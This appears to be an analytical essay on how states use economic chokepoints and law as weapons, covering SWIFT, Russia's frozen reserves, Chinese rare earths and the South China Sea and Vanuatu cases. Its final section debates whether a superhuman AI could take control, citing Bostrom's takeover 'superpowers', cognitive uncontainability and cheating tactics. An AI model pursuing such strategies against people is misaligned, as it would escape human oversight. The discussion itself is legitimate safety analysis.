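Guerrillas win by making a war too damaging for their opponent to continue. A government that controls part of the world economy can also do an opponent serious damage, without fighting. In March 2012 about 30 Iranian banks lost access to the service that banks use to send each other payment instructions across borders. Banks had set up that service in the 1970s because the telex was slow and expensive, not to use it as a weapon.

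In *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) explain how governments came to use such services against each other. They focus on chokepoints, the places in an economic network that others must use and that one actor can shut them out of.

### Why networks grow hubs

Farrell and Newman argue that economic networks tend to run through a few hubs, and that a state with authority over a hub gains power over everyone who uses it. Many scholars had expected globalisation to spread power, because countries that depend on each other's trade hurt themselves by attacking it.

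Suppose 100 banks want to message each other. Linking every pair directly takes 4,950 lines, but linking each bank to a central exchange takes 100. The next bank to join needs 100 new lines in the first system and one in the second. Each new member also makes the exchange more useful to banks outside it, so the biggest exchange tends to grow fastest. Even a better rival then has little to offer unless many banks move at once.

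The Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, or SWIFT, grew in this way. It carries messages rather than money. When an importer pays a supplier abroad, the importer's bank usually asks a partner bank in the supplier's country to make the payment, and SWIFT carries the request. *Financial Sanctions, SWIFT, and the Architecture of the International Payment System* (Cipriani, Goldberg and La Spada, 2023) traces SWIFT's origins to Citibank's attempt to make its partner banks adopt a messaging system it had developed. European banks feared an American monopoly, and in 1973 a group of 239 banks from 15 countries founded SWIFT as a cooperative. By 2020 more than 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries used it.

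SWIFT's founders put its headquarters near Brussels to avoid choosing between the rival financial centres of New York and London. Their choice also placed SWIFT under Belgian and European law.

### Watching the hub and closing it

A state with authority over a hub can read what passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's prison design, in which a guard at the centre could watch every cell. The state may also be able to shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. In game theory terms, the panopticon effect changes what a player knows, and the chokepoint effect removes actions that the opponent was counting on.

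In 1992 an international body that fights money laundering asked SWIFT for access to its records, and SWIFT refused. A former head of SWIFT recalled that its managers then began "to think the unthinkable", that governments might want their data. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury demanded the records by subpoena. SWIFT kept a copy in Virginia, which made it hard to refuse again. The Treasury searched the records for terrorist financing, and the programme stayed secret until newspapers revealed it in 2006.

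To use a hub on its territory as a weapon, a state needs laws that let it give the hub orders, and officials who can enforce them. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control lists sanctions targets and punishes companies that deal with them. The European Union had no equivalent, so it could act on SWIFT only when all its governments agreed.

The United States has had a similar advantage over the internet, but it used it for surveillance and not to cut other countries off. Its National Security Agency collected enormous amounts of foreign data from American companies and cables. The government had few legal means of making technology companies cut other countries off, and several administrations believed that an open internet was good for American business and for democracy. Other markets, such as oil, have no hub to control. Oil has so many buyers and sellers that no state can close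 the market to a rival by itself.

Farrell and Newman describe their cases as a first check on whether the theory is plausible. They chose two networks with strong Western hubs, so their evidence explains how a hub can become a weapon but gives little idea of how often it does.

### Iran and SWIFT

In January 2012 a private campaign led by prominent American diplomats accused SWIFT of helping Iran to finance its nuclear programme. The following month, a US Senate committee approved a measure that would let the US government punish SWIFT for serving Iranian banks. But SWIFT was a Belgian company, and it waited for a European decision, which needed written approval from all 27 EU governments, according to EUbusiness' *SWIFT to cut services for Iran firms blacklisted by EU*. The Belgian Treasury then confirmed that SWIFT had to comply. The company called disconnecting the Iranian banks "an extraordinary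 and unprecedented step" (Swift, 2012).

European countries also stopped buying Iranian oil that July. Iran's oil exports roughly halved and its currency lost more than half its value, though nobody can say how much of this the banking ban caused. In 2013 Iranians elected a president who had promised to seek relief from sanctions, and in 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme. Reconnection to SWIFT was one of its main demands, and the banks returned to the network in 2016.

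The United States left the agreement in 2018 and gave SWIFT six months to cut the banks off again or face sanctions. The EU was still in the agreement, so no European law required SWIFT to comply, but Cipriani and colleagues recount that it did so anyway. The American threat was enough, probably because no large bank can do without access to the dollar. This fits poorly with one part of Farrell and Newman's account, that in 2012 the United States might have struggled to use SWIFT against united European opposition.

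The second disconnection also achieved less. Iran enriched more uranium than before, and in 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. The first disconnection had helped to produce an agreement when six powers were jointly offering Iran a way out of sanctions, but the second produced none when one power acted alone and demanded much more.

### Russia's central bank reserves

Central banks hold reserves, mostly foreign bonds and deposits, to support their currency in a crisis. Russia had about $630 billion in February 2022 and had been preparing for sanctions. It had sold most of its dollar assets, leaving only 11 per cent of its reserves in dollars at the start of that year. But it held 34 per cent in euros and some in pounds and yen, and the governments that issue these currencies then imposed sanctions together.

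Four days after Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, EU Regulation 2022/334 banned transactions involving the Russian central bank's reserves. EU and G7 countries froze about €300 billion of these reserves, according to Banker's *Euroclear облекчи правилата за притежателите на замразени руски ценни книжа* (2026). Most of them were at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and other investors.

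The EU had to renew its sanctions unanimously every six months, so a single government could have released the assets. On 12 December 2025 the EU adopted a regulation that keeps them frozen indefinitely, using an emergency article of its treaty that requires only a qualified majority. Russia's central bank has challenged the regulation in the EU's court in Luxembourg.

Euroclear held €204 billion of sanctioned Russian assets at the end of September 2026, including private holdings that Banker puts at about €13 billion. Berliner Zeitung's *Streit um 200 Milliarden Euro* (2026) explains that the EU has not confiscated the assets themselves. When a Russian-owned bond matures, Euroclear cannot pay out the cash, so it invests the money. These investments earned €3.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The EU takes most of the profit to support Ukraine and has received about €8 billion since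 July 2024.

In May 2026 a Moscow court awarded Russia's central bank damages of about €200 billion against Euroclear, and in October a higher court rejected Euroclear's latest appeal. Ukrainian politicians want to use the frozen assets directly. In December 2025 EU leaders considered lending Ukraine money against the assets, but Belgium feared that it would have to cover any losses, and the EU leaders agreed to borrow €90 billion jointly instead. Senior officials told the Kyiv Independent that using the assets was now their least desired option (*Russia's legal siege over assets continues*, 2026).

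The freeze cut Russia off from nearly half its reserves but did not make it withdraw from Ukraine. The rouble fell sharply at first. Russia's central bank raised interest rates to 20 per cent and restricted the movement of money abroad, and customers kept paying for Russian oil and gas. Within about two months the rouble had returned to its pre-war level.

### China's rare-earth controls

Rare earths are 17 metals that manufacturers use in small quantities, especially for the strong magnets in electric motors, wind turbines and missile guidance systems. Most are fairly common, but refining them is difficult and dirty. China built its industry over several decades with low costs and state support, while mines elsewhere closed. Estimates of China's share of world refining range from about 70 per cent (Exame, *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA*, 2026) to 90 per cent.

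After President Trump announced new tariffs in April 2025, China began requiring a licence to export seven of the metals and the magnets made from them. Ford closed a car plant in Chicago for a week in May because it was short of magnets. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Weaponizing Interdependence* points out that China answered through supply chains rather than by selling its large holdings of American government bonds.

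In October China announced much broader rules. Companies anywhere would need its permission to export products containing more than 0.1 per cent Chinese rare-earth material, as Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025) reports. The same would apply to products made with Chinese rare-earth technology. The United States had long claimed similar authority over foreign goods made with American technology, including AI chips.

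When China held back rare earths from Japan during a territorial dispute in 2010, it denied that there was any ban. By 2025 it had the institutions that Farrell and Newman's theory requires: an export control law, passed in 2020, and a ministry that could decide who got a licence.

Trump threatened a further 100 per cent tariff and a ban on exports of critical software. He and President Xi Jinping then agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. China suspended the October rules for a year, before most of them had taken effect. In return, according to Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025), the United States reportedly delayed a rule extending its own export restrictions to companies half-owned by firms on its blacklist. It also cut its average tariff on Chinese goods from 57 to 47 per cent.

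China extended its suspensions in November 2026, but only for two months.

| Chinese measure | What it covers | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Ban on exporting gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | On hold until 27 January 2027 |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets | In force |
| October 2025 | Wider licensing, including some goods made abroad | On hold until 10 January 2027 |

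China still bans exports of these materials to American military users, according to an analyst quoted in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The trade truce expires on 10 January, and in late November Washington announced plans for a new 20 per cent tariff on China. China has therefore gained much from its October rules while hardly using them, and it can bring them back at short notice.

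### How often sanctions work

Governments use sanctions far more than they used to. Cipriani and colleagues count 52 new cases in the 1950s and 257 in the 2010s. The best-known estimate of how often sanctions succeed comes from the 1990 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, in which Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott counted 40 successes in 115 cases since 1914, or 34 per cent.

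They gave each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the scores and counted 9 or more as a success. A case could therefore count as a success even if other pressures, including war, also contributed to the outcome.

Robert Pape went through the same 40 successes in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) and accepted only five, about 4 per cent of the 115 cases.

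| Pape's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Force decided the outcome | 18 |
| The target made no concession | 8 |
| A trade dispute, not a case of sanctions | 6 |
| Impossible to tell | 3 |
| Sanctions succeeded | 5 |

Pape wanted to know whether sanctions can replace war, so he gave them no credit when force better explained the outcome. For example, the original list includes the Allied blockades of Germany in both world wars, which hurt Germany but did not defeat it by themselves. Elliott replied in 1998 that governments often combine sanctions with force, and that a useful contribution should count. Pape also disagreed about what happened in eight cases, where he found no concession, but most of the gap between the two figures comes from asking different questions. Pape's figure is more useful to a government choosing between sanctions and war, and Hufbauer's to one that has already decided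 to use several kinds of pressure.

Iran's 2015 agreement would probably count as a success by Hufbauer's method. Pape could object that Iran also feared Israeli air strikes.

Success also depends on the aim. In the 2007 edition, Hufbauer and his colleagues found that sanctions worked in about half the cases with modest aims, such as freeing a prisoner, but in only about a fifth of attempts to stop a military adventure. By that standard, the failure to stop Russia's invasion was normal. Both counts leave out many threats that succeeded without being carried out, so they may underestimate a chokepoint's value to its owner.

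### Leaving the hub

A country that fears a chokepoint can build a way around it. China began work on its own payment system, CIPS, in 2012 after Iranian banks were banned from SWIFT, and Russia started its own messaging system, SPFS, in 2014 after Western politicians threatened to exclude it from SWIFT, according to IESE Insight. CIPS handled about 175 trillion yuan (roughly $24 trillion) in 2024, over 40 per cent more than the year before. But China's currency accounted for only about 3 per cent of payments through SWIFT in 2025, compared with nearly half for the dollar. Few foreign banks use SPFS, and the US Treasury has warned that it may punish those that join.

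Central banks have also moved some of their reserves out of dollars. The dollar's share fell from about 71 per cent in 2000 to about 57 per cent in 2025, though most of the fall came before Russia's reserves were frozen. Much of the money went into currencies such as the Australian and Canadian dollars, whose governments also imposed sanctions on Russia. Gold offers better protection because a country can keep it in its own vaults. Central banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes in each year from 2022 to 2024, about twice their usual amount in the previous decade, and roughly 860 tonnes in 2025.

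Countries that depend on Chinese minerals are building stockpiles. In February 2026 the United States announced one worth about $12 billion. A stockpile can keep factories running through a short dispute, but the factories will eventually need a new supplier.

The Economist's *Xi Jinping's weaponisation of rare-earth elements from China will ultimately backfire* argues that China's control of rare earths becomes a weaker weapon each time China uses it, because customers look for alternatives. BMW and Renault already sell electric cars whose motors contain no rare earths. Suppose another carmaker could redesign its motors for €100 million, and losing its supply of rare-earth magnets would cost it €400 million. The redesign is worthwhile only if the chance of losing the supply is above one in four. Many managers would have put the chance below that before China restricted exports in April 2025,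 and above it afterwards.

The argument is right that power is lost, but the loss can be very slow. After the 2010 dispute, Japan invested in an Australian producer and built up stocks. It took more than a decade to reduce China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90 per cent to about 60 per cent, and Japan was still exposed. Prices also fell once the crisis had passed, and the main American producer went bankrupt in 2015. China can therefore regain some of its power by selling cheaply until its new competitors fail. Most banks did not expect SWIFT to cut them off, and its traffic grew from 6.5 billion messages in 2016 to 9.5 billion in 2020, even though it cut off Iran for the second time during that period.

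### What a better strategist could add

The idea of using a hub as a weapon is old and fairly easy to think of. Before the First World War, Britain dominated the world's telegraph cables and shipping insurance, and its planners worked out how to use this position to wreck an enemy's economy. In 2012 a private campaign group could see that SWIFT mattered to Iran. A superhuman AI might still find chokepoints that nobody has noticed, such as a factory that makes an obscure part for hundreds of others, or estimate more accurately how long an opponent's stocks will last.

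Finding a chokepoint does not give anyone the power to close it. The United States and Europe had authority over SWIFT because banks, for their own convenience, had spent almost forty years making it indispensable. Chinese officials valued rare earths for strategic reasons, but Chinese companies won the market mainly by selling cheaply. A strategist starting with nothing could not have bought either position quickly, because customers join a hub when they expect it to stay open to them.

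Closing a hub also takes many people's cooperation. Any one of 27 governments could have blocked the European decision on Iran. Belgium's fears helped stop the EU from lending against Russia's reserves. After a government gives the order, banks and exporters have to carry it out, and some will look for ways to keep their customers. China has an easier task because one government controls both the companies and the licences.

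How long the advantage lasts depends on what the target has lost. Russia stabilised its currency within two months because it could still sell oil and gas. Iran found no adequate replacement for SWIFT in almost four years. A new rare-earth mine and refinery can easily take ten years to build, so the United States may still depend on China for some of these metals in the mid-2030s.

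## How law and claims of legitimacy redefine a contest

A government that controls no chokepoint may still find a legal way to stop an opponent. In 2012 Russia was sending attack helicopters by ship to the Syrian government, which was fighting rebels. Britain could not have stopped the ship by force without risking a wider war. Instead, it persuaded the ship's British insurer, Standard Club, to cancel the policy, and the Russians had to send the ship home. Finkelstein (2017), reviewing the law professor Orde Kittrie's book *Lawfare*, gives this as a little-known example of lawfare, the use of law to achieve an aim otherwise sought by military force.

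### What people mean by lawfare

The American air force lawyer Dunlap (2001), in *Law and Military Interventions*, gave "lawfare" its modern meaning, a method of warfare that uses law "as a means of realizing a military objective". He worried mostly about enemies who could not beat American forces and instead tried to convince American voters that their army was breaking the laws of war. By 2009 his definition covered "using—or misusing—law" in place of ordinary military means; Dunlap (2009) gives both versions. Dunlap (2017), in *Lawfare 101*, calls lawfare "ideologically neutral", a weapon that can do good or evil depending on who uses it. In one of his American examples, the United States used a contract to buy up commercial satellite pictures of Afghanistan early in the war there, so that al-Qaeda could not get them.

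Kittrie divides lawfare into two forms. One uses legal tools to produce an effect that would normally take force, as Britain did with the helicopters. The other, which he calls "compliance-leverage disparity", exploits an opponent's greater respect for the law. Fighters who hide weapons in a hospital, for example, are protected only if the enemy is reluctant to bomb hospitals.

In the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft bombed the Al Firdos bunker in Baghdad, which planners believed was a command centre. Families of Iraqi officials were sheltering there, and television showed rescuers carrying out the bodies. Coalition leaders then almost stopped bombing central Baghdad, a result Iraq's air defences had failed to achieve. In Dunlap's view, the attack was lawful, and the coalition held back because it looked like a crime. Iraq may not have planned this, but he believes later groups studied the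 episode and began deliberately endangering civilians. He also warns armies against promising more restraint than the law requires, because each civilian death then looks illegal and the enemy has more reason to hide among civilians.

Many people now use "lawfare" as an insult for lawsuits they dislike. A government accused of torture can call the case lawfare to suggest that the victim is helping an enemy. A blog post from King's College London points out that, outside an armed conflict, it is far from clear how lawfare in this sense differs from ordinary human rights litigation. Finkelstein similarly criticises Kittrie for applying the word to the Palestinian Authority's attempts to win recognition as a state. She replies that Palestinians believe they are entitled to a state, so their legal efforts are not merely a substitute for military tactics. She would keep the word for legal steps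 designed to replace military measures or achieve military goals. This limit is sensible, and it leaves open whether any particular claim is right.

### How a claim comes to change anything

In *Speech Acts* (1969), the philosopher John Searle distinguished rules that regulate an activity from rules that create one. A rule about which side of the road to use regulates driving, which people could do before the rule existed. But nobody could give checkmate without the rules of chess. Someone who ignores them can still move the pieces, but he isn't playing chess. Searle called rules that create an activity constitutive and wrote them in the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a certain printed piece of paper counts as money in Japan. He later argued that such facts last only as long as people accept them.

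Conflicts involve both kinds of rule. The ban on attacking hospitals regulates fighting that would happen anyway, but borders and fishing zones exist only because of constitutive rules. A navy can occupy a reef without anyone's agreement, but it cannot by itself make the surrounding water count as its country's.

A legal claim therefore changes a contest only when somebody acts on it. The helicopters turned back because an insurer's managers cancelled a policy, and the bombing of central Baghdad nearly stopped because coalition leaders gave an order. In other cases the person who acts is a judge, an ally, an official or a voter.

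Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde apply a similar idea to emergencies in *Security* (1998), the main statement of securitization theory. In a "securitizing move", a leader claims that the survival of something people value is under threat, and asks for measures that normal politics would not allow. The issue becomes a matter of security only once an audience accepts the claim, whether or not the threat is real.

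Critics object that the theory is vague about which audience counts. The audience that matters is the one whose help the claimant cannot do without. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the American and British governments claimed that Iraqi weapons of mass destruction required urgent action. They could not get the United Nations Security Council to authorise an invasion, but the House of Commons backed one by 412 votes to 149, and Congress had already approved it. They invaded and found no stockpiles of such weapons. The Council's refusal damaged their legitimacy abroad, but they needed soldiers and money more, and they could get those at home.

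### Artificial islands in the South China Sea

China claims most of the South China Sea, inside a line of nine dashes on its maps. The Philippines and several other neighbours claim parts of the same area. In 2012, after a standoff with Philippine ships, China took control of Scarborough Shoal, a reef that Filipino fishermen use. In January 2013 the Philippines began a case under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a treaty both countries had ratified. China refused to take part.

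While the case was running, China piled sand onto seven reefs in the Spratly Islands and created about 1,300 hectares of new land, with three long runways. The runways were useful regardless of what anyone thought of them, but the reefs' legal status depended on the treaty, which gives a country different rights around different kinds of feature. The areas in the table assume the feature is a single point with no other coast nearby.

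| Feature | Rights to fish and minerals | Area of sea | Examples from the 2016 ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural island that can support people or an economy | To 200 nautical miles | 431,000 km² | None in the Spratlys |
| Natural rock that cannot | To 12 nautical miles | 1,550 km² | Scarborough Shoal, Fiery Cross |
| Reef that is dry only at low tide | None of its own | 0 | Mischief Reef, Subi Reef |
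| Artificial island | None | 0 | |

Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, an island can give a state rights over nearly 280 times as much sea as a rock can. The treaty counts only naturally formed land, so China could not turn a reef into a legal island by adding sand. It could build a working air base there without gaining any fishing rights.

On 12 July 2016 the five arbitrators ruled unanimously for the Philippines on nearly every point. USPACOM's *The 2016 South China Sea Arbitral Award* (2026), a notice from the American military command for the Pacific, summarises the ruling. The arbitrators found that China's "historic rights" had no legal basis where they went beyond the treaty. They also found that China had interfered with Philippine fishing and oil exploration, severely and irreparably harmed coral reefs, and aggravated the dispute by building islands during the case.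 They did not decide who owns the rocks, because the treaty does not cover ownership of land.

*South China Sea Arbitration at 10* (Hong, 2026) discusses China's main objection, which concerns consent. In 2006 China used its right under the treaty to opt out of compulsory arbitration over sea boundaries, and it later argued that the Philippine case was really about boundaries and ownership. The Philippines had framed its questions to avoid both, asking what kind of feature each reef was, which the arbitrators could answer without drawing a boundary. The arbitrators decided that they had authority over most of the case, and the treaty gave them the power to make that decision.

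### China's legal warfare

China had prepared for contests of this kind. In 1996 President Jiang Zemin told Chinese legal experts that "we must be adept at using international law as a weapon", according to the Washington Examiner's *Sue the Bastards*. In 2003 China adopted the "three warfares", a doctrine of psychological, media and legal warfare. The analyst Dean Cheng, whom Dunlap quotes, explains from Chinese sources that in legal warfare a side argues that it is obeying the law, accuses its opponent of breaking it, and defends its own conduct where it has broken the law too. Goldenziel (2020), in *Law as a Battlefield*, complained that the United States had no similar doctrine. The American command in the Pacific now has a Counter-Lawfare Center, which wrote the notice on the 2016 ruling.

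China's recent conduct at Scarborough Shoal fits Cheng's description. In November 2024 it published official baselines around the reef, the lines from which a country measures its territorial waters. In September 2025 it declared a nature reserve there, so its coast guard can now claim to be protecting wildlife when it turns away Filipino fishermen. The next month, China cited the reserve as a reason to keep others out.

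China also punishes people who press legal claims against it. Collinson (2026) reports that in 2025 China banned Francis Tolentino from its territory. Tolentino, a former Philippine senator, had sponsored a law setting out the Philippines' sea zones. In 2019 Hong Kong turned away a former foreign secretary and a retired Supreme Court judge who had filed a complaint against Chinese officials at the International Criminal Court.

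### What the ruling changed

The ruling did not make China leave. China declared the award "null and void" the same day, and over the next few years put missiles and combat aircraft on three of its artificial islands. In June 2024 Chinese coast guards boarded Philippine navy boats and seriously wounded a sailor. In May 2026 China installed a floating structure with people on board inside the lagoon at Scarborough Shoal. The accounts of these incidents come from USPACOM, which supports the Philippines, but China openly rejects the ruling. The arbitrators had no means of enforcing it, and China can veto any Security Council action.

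Fulcrum's *The 2016 South China Sea Arbitration Award Did Not Fail* argues that the ruling has still changed how countries in the region understand and contest claims at sea. *Manila Marks a Decade of the South China Sea Ruling* (Teng-Westergaard, 2026) reports that in July 2026 New Zealand and 13 other countries issued a statement supporting the ruling. Governments can accept a rule for others more readily than for themselves. Japan, for example, joined the statement but claims 200 miles of sea around Okinotorishima, two tiny outcrops that it has surrounded with concrete.

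A ruling that nobody enforces can still help countries to act together. Suppose two countries can each send fishing boats into water that a stronger neighbour claims. If both do, the neighbour cannot block them all, and each country gains 2. If only one does, it loses 3. A country that keeps its boats at home gets 0. A country that thinks the other will send boats with probability q expects 2q − 3(1 − q) from sending its own, which is positive only when q is above 0.6. Suppose a court then rules that the neighbour has no right to the water. The payoffs stay the same, but if the ruling raises each country's estimate of q from 0.5 to 0.7, both send their boats.

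Something like this may have happened in the South China Sea, where American, Australian and Japanese ships have joined Philippine patrols since 2024. But all three countries had other reasons to resist China, and the United States has a defence treaty with the Philippines. The winner also has to act on a ruling for it to matter, and the Philippines did little with this one until 2022, because President Rodrigo Duterte wanted Chinese investment.

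### Vanuatu asks the World Court about climate change

Vanuatu, a Pacific country of about 300,000 people, cannot force large countries to cut their emissions. In 2019 Pacific law students there started a campaign to ask the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, what international law requires states to do about climate change. Vanuatu's government took up the idea.

The International Court of Justice can settle a dispute between states only if they have accepted its authority, and the largest greenhouse gas emitters would not have agreed to be sued. But the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, can ask the Court for an advisory opinion. Such an opinion isn't binding, so by seeking one, Vanuatu gave up the chance of an enforceable judgment so that it could get an answer.

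Cornerstone Barristers' *How the Climate Change Advisory Opinion from the International Court of Justice* (2026) describes how the General Assembly then sent the question to the Court in 2023. The judges received 91 written statements and heard 96 states, the most that had ever taken part in such a case. In July 2025 they concluded unanimously that states must use all the means at their disposal to prevent significant harm to the climate. A state that fails to do so may be legally responsible for the damage.

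Judges in several countries soon began to use the opinion:

- In September 2025 a Canadian court struck out a claim by indigenous leaders because it was too broad, but let them rewrite it. The court said that Canadian judges could consider the opinion when interpreting Canadian law.
- In January 2026 a Dutch court ordered the government to strengthen its climate policy and do more to protect Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean. The judges cited the opinion, but an appeal could still overturn their decision.
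- In June 2026 a Paris court gave the oil company TotalEnergies six months to update its plan for preventing harm so that it includes emissions from the fuel its customers burn. Total had argued that the French law behind the case did not cover global warming, and the court relied heavily on the opinion in rejecting this.

The Paris case is the best evidence that the opinion affected a result, although Total may comply without pumping any less oil. The opinion's effect in the Bonaire case is harder to judge. According to Freshfields' *The Bonaire climate case*, both sides had cited it, and Dutch courts had ordered the government to cut emissions years earlier. In *Global Trends in Climate Litigation*, Setzer and Higham (2026) count more than 3,600 climate cases in 62 countries since 1986 and warn that winning in court does not automatically change policy. Opponents can also ask lawmakers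 to change the rules back. New Zealand's government, for example, has announced plans for a law to protect companies from climate liability.

Vanuatu had less success in diplomacy. In May 2026 the General Assembly voted 141 to 8, with 28 abstentions, for a resolution that welcomed the opinion and called climate change "an unprecedented challenge of civilizational proportions". Large emitters had already got the text toned down, according to an agency report in The Jordan Times, *UN members reinforce nations' climate change obligations*. The Indian Express' *US, Russia vote against climate resolution on greenhouse emissions at UN* reports that the United States had also urged other countries to press Vanuatu to withdraw the resolution.

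The annual UN climate talks work by consensus, so a few countries can block what a large majority wants. In 2025 Saudi Arabia kept the opinion out of the final texts, calling it a "red, red line". In November 2026 Vanuatu again asked governments to be guided by the opinion, but the draft of the main agreement did not mention fossil fuels. The Quint's *How Did the COP31 Climate Talks Fall Apart* lists Vanuatu among the countries that rejected the draft, and the talks ended without an overall agreement. In securitization theory's terms, 141 governments accepted that there was an emergency but did not agree on emergency measures.

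Nobody has shown that the opinion has reduced emissions, and it is too recent for a fair test. Advisory opinions can take years to have an effect. In 2019 the same Court advised Britain to give up the Chagos Islands. Britain rejected the advice at first but later negotiated the islands' return to Mauritius. The Star's *World Court climate opinion turns up the legal heat on governments* (2025) mentions this precedent.

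Vanuatu's campaign changed the rules, since oil companies and governments now face arguments in court that they could dismiss more easily before. It was not lawfare in Dunlap's sense, because no army could have achieved its aim. Writers for the online magazine Lawfare prefer the term "legal statecraft" for peacetime efforts like this one.

### Why a good argument is not enough

In 2011, before Vanuatu's campaign, Palau and the Marshall Islands began a similar one but dropped it after opposition from the United States and others. The Philippines' lawyers did something harder than thinking of such a campaign when they found questions that China's opt-out did not cover. A superhuman AI might be very good at this kind of work because it could search every treaty and past judgment for an argument or a court that others had missed.

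Legal campaigns need far less money and equipment than an armoured division or an atomic bomb, and students started Vanuatu's campaign. But China also needed dredgers and ships to hold the reefs while it argued about them, and winning its case did not enable the Philippines to remove those ships.

Legal claims differ from other rule changes mainly because they have no effect until other people accept them and act. A surprise attack through a forest can work without anyone's approval. The people who accept a legal claim need not include the opponent, and China has never accepted the 2016 ruling. An AI could have written Vanuatu's arguments, but it could not have voted in the General Assembly or sat as a judge. If it were more persuasive than any human lawyer, as some experiments on AI persuasion suggest it might be, it could win over more of the people who vote and judge, but they could still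 change their minds or change the law.

Lawyers also have to make their case in public, so their opponents see it coming, and the process is slow. Vanuatu waited six years for its opinion. The Philippines waited three and a half years for its ruling, and by then China had already built its islands.

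## Does an open world hinder a superhuman AI or favour it?

The German generals of 1940 and Vanuatu's lawyers were up against other people, so their successes don't directly show what would happen if one side were far more intelligent than the other. According to the horizon argument, intelligence is less of an advantage in an open world than in chess because nobody can see far enough ahead, but according to the search argument, it is a greater advantage because there are more options to find.

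### The horizon argument

Barak and Edelman gave a detailed version of the horizon argument in 2022. On the forum LessWrong, where they also posted *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, they noted that it fits Barak's views better than Edelman's. The argument has three premises:

1. Programs such as AlphaZero became superhuman by practising an enormous number of times under exact rules.
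2. Conflicts in which the rules change offer no such practice.
3. Beyond some horizon, outcomes become unpredictable to everyone, so a much better analyst has little advantage over a simple rule of thumb.

Chess suits practice because each position has few legal moves, and a program can go back to a position and try something else. Barak and Edelman also point out that trial and error works badly when the reward comes only after many steps. If each step has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, about 60 per cent of ten-step attempts will reach the reward, but only 0.6 per cent of hundred-step attempts will. A program would therefore learn almost nothing from most of its long attempts.

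War also lacks the clear score that AlphaZero received after every game. Mind Matters' *Why AI Can’t Win Wars As If Wars Were Chess Games* argues that often neither side in a human conflict truly understands what it was trying to achieve, even afterwards.

Barak and Edelman illustrate the third premise with a figure they call a cartoon because it does not plot data. In it, predicting further ahead at first takes more skill and more information, but beyond some point extra skill no longer helps. Weather forecasting follows this pattern. Large computer simulations are most useful for forecasts of days to weeks, and their advantage over simpler methods shrinks beyond that.

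Barak and Edelman then compare two ways a company might use AI. An "AI advisor" suggests a decision and explains what it should achieve, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share. People make the decision and can check the result. An "AI CEO" follows a long strategy that nobody can summarise, like a queen sacrifice in chess that a player can understand only by working through a vast number of replies. The company's directors would have to trust it blindly for years. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies would work outside games, because the real world is too unpredictable for plans with so many branches.

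### The search argument

The best-known proponent of the search argument is the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. It also has three premises:

1. An open world contains more possible actions than any rulebook, which gives the better searcher more room.
2. The weaker side cannot set limits on actions it has not imagined.
3. Finding such actions is mental work, so a better mind will find more of them.

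Even in chess, two people playing in a real room have more options than the rules describe. One player could choose a move likely to fool this particular opponent, or try to annoy him. She could bribe him with sweets, drug him, switch the pieces while he looks away, pay the referee, or tamper with the cameras so that he appears to have cheated. If she only wanted the prize money, she could get it some other way. Much of this is cheating, but all of it is possible. This makes the room a rich domain, meaning that nobody could list every strategy available in it. Supporters of the search argument think almost every real setting is like this, because most things in the world affect many others.

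An agent is cognitively uncontainable if people cannot think of all the strategies it might use. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article on Arbital, a reference site for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on AI, uses the chess computer Deep Blue as an example. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well by making those moves. An agent is strongly uncontainable if it also knows facts that people don't, so that they would not recognise its strategy as a good one even if they saw it in advance. Someone in the 11th century could understand cooling a house with river water, but would not see from a sketch why an air conditioner should work.

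In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) turns the Deep Blue example into a proof. If a person could accurately predict the decisions of a system smarter than any human, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the system, which is a contradiction. But the proof works only where greater intelligence makes a difference. Arbital gives noughts and crosses as a counterexample, since even a perfect player can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategy. Yampolskiy also accepts that people can predict a smarter system better than chance. Deep Blue's programmers knew it would try to win, even though they did not know which moves it would make.

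The third premise resembles an idea in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary, Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. One is strategizing, which means achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition. The others are improving its own intelligence, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity.

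Barak and Edelman expect AI to become very good at hacking and at least some scientific research, but they regard these as work for engineers rather than leaders. They doubt it would have much advantage in strategizing. They are also sceptical about manipulation, because even a clever adult struggles to persuade a dog to give up a bone. A LessWrong commenter replied that he is still better at this than another dog would be, because he can distract the dog or offer it something it wants more.

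### Unpredictability limits both sides

Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches 1,000. A human staff starts with an error of 1, so it can forecast about ten days ahead. An AI with far better data and models starts with an error of 0.001 and can forecast about twenty days ahead. Making the initial error a thousand times smaller has only doubled the range of the forecast, which is the kind of diminishing return that Barak and Edelman describe. But between the tenth day and the twentieth, only the AI can forecast. After that neither can, so unpredictability has reduced the AI's advantage without giving the humans one.

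Another commenter observed that Barak and Edelman seem to imply that humans are already almost as good at long-term strategy as it is possible to be. That would be a surprising coincidence, and their evidence does not establish it.

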